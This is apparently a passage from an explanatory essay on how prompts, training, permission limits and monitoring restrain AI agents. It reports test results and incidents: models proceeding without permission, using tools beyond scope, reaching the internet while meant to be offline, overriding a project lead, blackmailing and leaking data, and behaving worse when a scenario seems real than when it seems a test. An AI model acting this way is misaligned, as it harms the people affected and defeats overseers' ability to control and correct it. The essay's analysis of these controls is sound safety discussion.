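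OpenAI's own figures look much better. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about one warning in 1,600 tasks. Both results can be right. AISI tested difficult cyber challenges, where breaking a rule may be a way around an obstacle, and an agent that behaves well in nearly all tasks could still break rules often in those. Even at the simulation's low rate, a company that ran 100,000 such tasks a month would see about 63 serious warnings.

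*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had dropped an October release of its next version, plans that became public on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

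The coverage gives neither the wording of the instructions nor a failure rate, so it's unclear whether the model carried on without permission because it ignored a rule about asking or because nobody had said when it should ask. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The manager wants an agent that keeps trying when a file won't open, unless she has locked it.

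### Prompts that make behaviour worse

A small change to a prompt can also do widespread harm. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which took effect without any retraining.

*From 8B to Frontier* tested a version of the system prompt that said all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information about stakeholders. It raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small open model, from 18% to 68%, and the leak rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 54% to 100%. A developer might write something like this to make an agent more resourceful, without thinking about blackmail. The newest Claude and GPT models stayed at 0 to 1% even with this prompt.

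Anyone with access to a prompt can change it immediately, which makes it both convenient and risky. A company can reduce the risk by having a second person approve each change and rerunning its test cases before the new prompt goes live.

### Prompts and three other controls

Prompts are only one way to restrain an agent. The table compares them with training, permissions and monitoring. The times are rough estimates.

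| Control | Who holds it | How fast they can change it | Does it depend on the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user and the developer of the product | Seconds | Yes |
| Training towards written principles | The company that trains the model | Months | It aims to produce cooperation but can't guarantee it |
| Limits on permissions | Whoever runs the accounts and computers the agent uses | Minutes | No, as long as the limits have no gaps |
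| Monitoring | The model's provider or whoever runs the agent | Minutes to adjust, weeks to build | Only a little, but someone must stop the agent in time |

Training can change what a model does when its prompt omits a rule. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe the behaviour the companies want. Among other things, the constitution asks Claude not to sabotage or secretly withhold effort on tasks from the people it works for, and to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

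This kind of training can work well beyond the cases it covers. Anthropic reports training a model on a small set of conversations in which it only advises a person on an ethical dilemma. This reduced agentic misalignment to zero in tests where the model had to act. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 overrode the project lead in 13 of 20 runs. It did so openly, as one would expect from the constitution's rule against secret sabotage, but most models from other companies were open about it too. The manager can't do this training herself, though she can choose a different model.

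She can limit permissions, for example with a login that opens only the copy of the database. Advice in IT Brief UK is to block open internet access for agents by default and grant it only when a task needs it. But barriers can have gaps, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, and a barrier with a gap works only until the agent finds and uses the gap. A less persistent model may make a weak barrier look sound. Limits also can't help with actions the agent needs for its job. For example, restricting the login of an agent that has to send letters won't stop it from promising a refund in one.

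Monitoring can catch some of those actions. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

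An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The shop's agent could merge thousands of records in that time. The report doesn't say whether anyone had told the OpenAI agent to stay offline, so the rule may have been built into the barrier and never given as an instruction.

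In *From 8B to Frontier*, a notice that a compliance team would review the model's actions lowered GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 71% but left DeepSeek V3.2's at 94%. The notice was only text in the prompt, so its effect depended on how each model responded to it. An actual monitor that could pause the run would have stopped at least some of the blackmail emails from either model.

### Will instructions still matter to more capable systems?

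Ma and colleagues, who designed the course on stating requirements, give the best reason to think that people will always have to say what they want. In their study, an optimiser never added the rule about crossing out the winning cells because nothing in the prompts suggested it. A much more capable model would have had no more information about the rule.

However, a future agent may see much more than a prompt. If it can read the manager's old letters, it may work out that she never offers refunds by email. She would then mostly need to state what is not in her records and what she hasn't decided yet, such as whether to accept the first request to pay in instalments.

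Others expect models to infer most of this. Altman's 2022 prediction is close to that view, though he still thought people would tell the computer what they wanted. Some evidence already supports their view. Models in Yang and colleagues' study often met requirements that the prompts left out, and Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt without a measurable loss on its coding tests.

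However, guessing what someone would like is much safer than guessing what they would permit. Choosing the wrong format for a letter wastes a minute of the manager's time, but wrongly assuming that she wouldn't mind the agent deleting some old accounts may destroy accounts she wanted to keep. GPT-6 Astra was guessing about permission when it reasoned that an action was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it. Better inference should reduce such errors, but an agent that is usually right about what people want may have less reason to ask them.

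A third view is that an instruction restrains only a system already disposed to obey. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, comes close to this view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He accepts a chain of command as a good plan for now but calls it "Obvious Nonsense" as a long-term outlook, and he doubts that people could necessarily choose to keep a sufficiently capable AI as a "mere tool". The way prompts work supports the broader claim, because a prompt can only select among dispositions that came from training. That would explain why one safety instruction cut blackmail from 95% to 10% in one DeepSeek model and did nothing in another.

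The first of those results also supports a counterargument. DeepSeek V4 Flash tended to behave badly by default, yet it followed the instruction in nine runs out of ten. Evidently a model can have bad habits where no rule applies and still have a strong tendency to obey explicit rules. Developers can train that tendency further, as OpenAI did when its model forgot instructions on long runs.

Mowshowitz, however, worries about systems more capable than these, and developers can correct only the behavior their tests reveal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more than eight times as often when it classified the situation as real as when it classified it as a test. A more capable model that could always distinguish tests from real use might obey every instruction in testing and still ignore some in real use.
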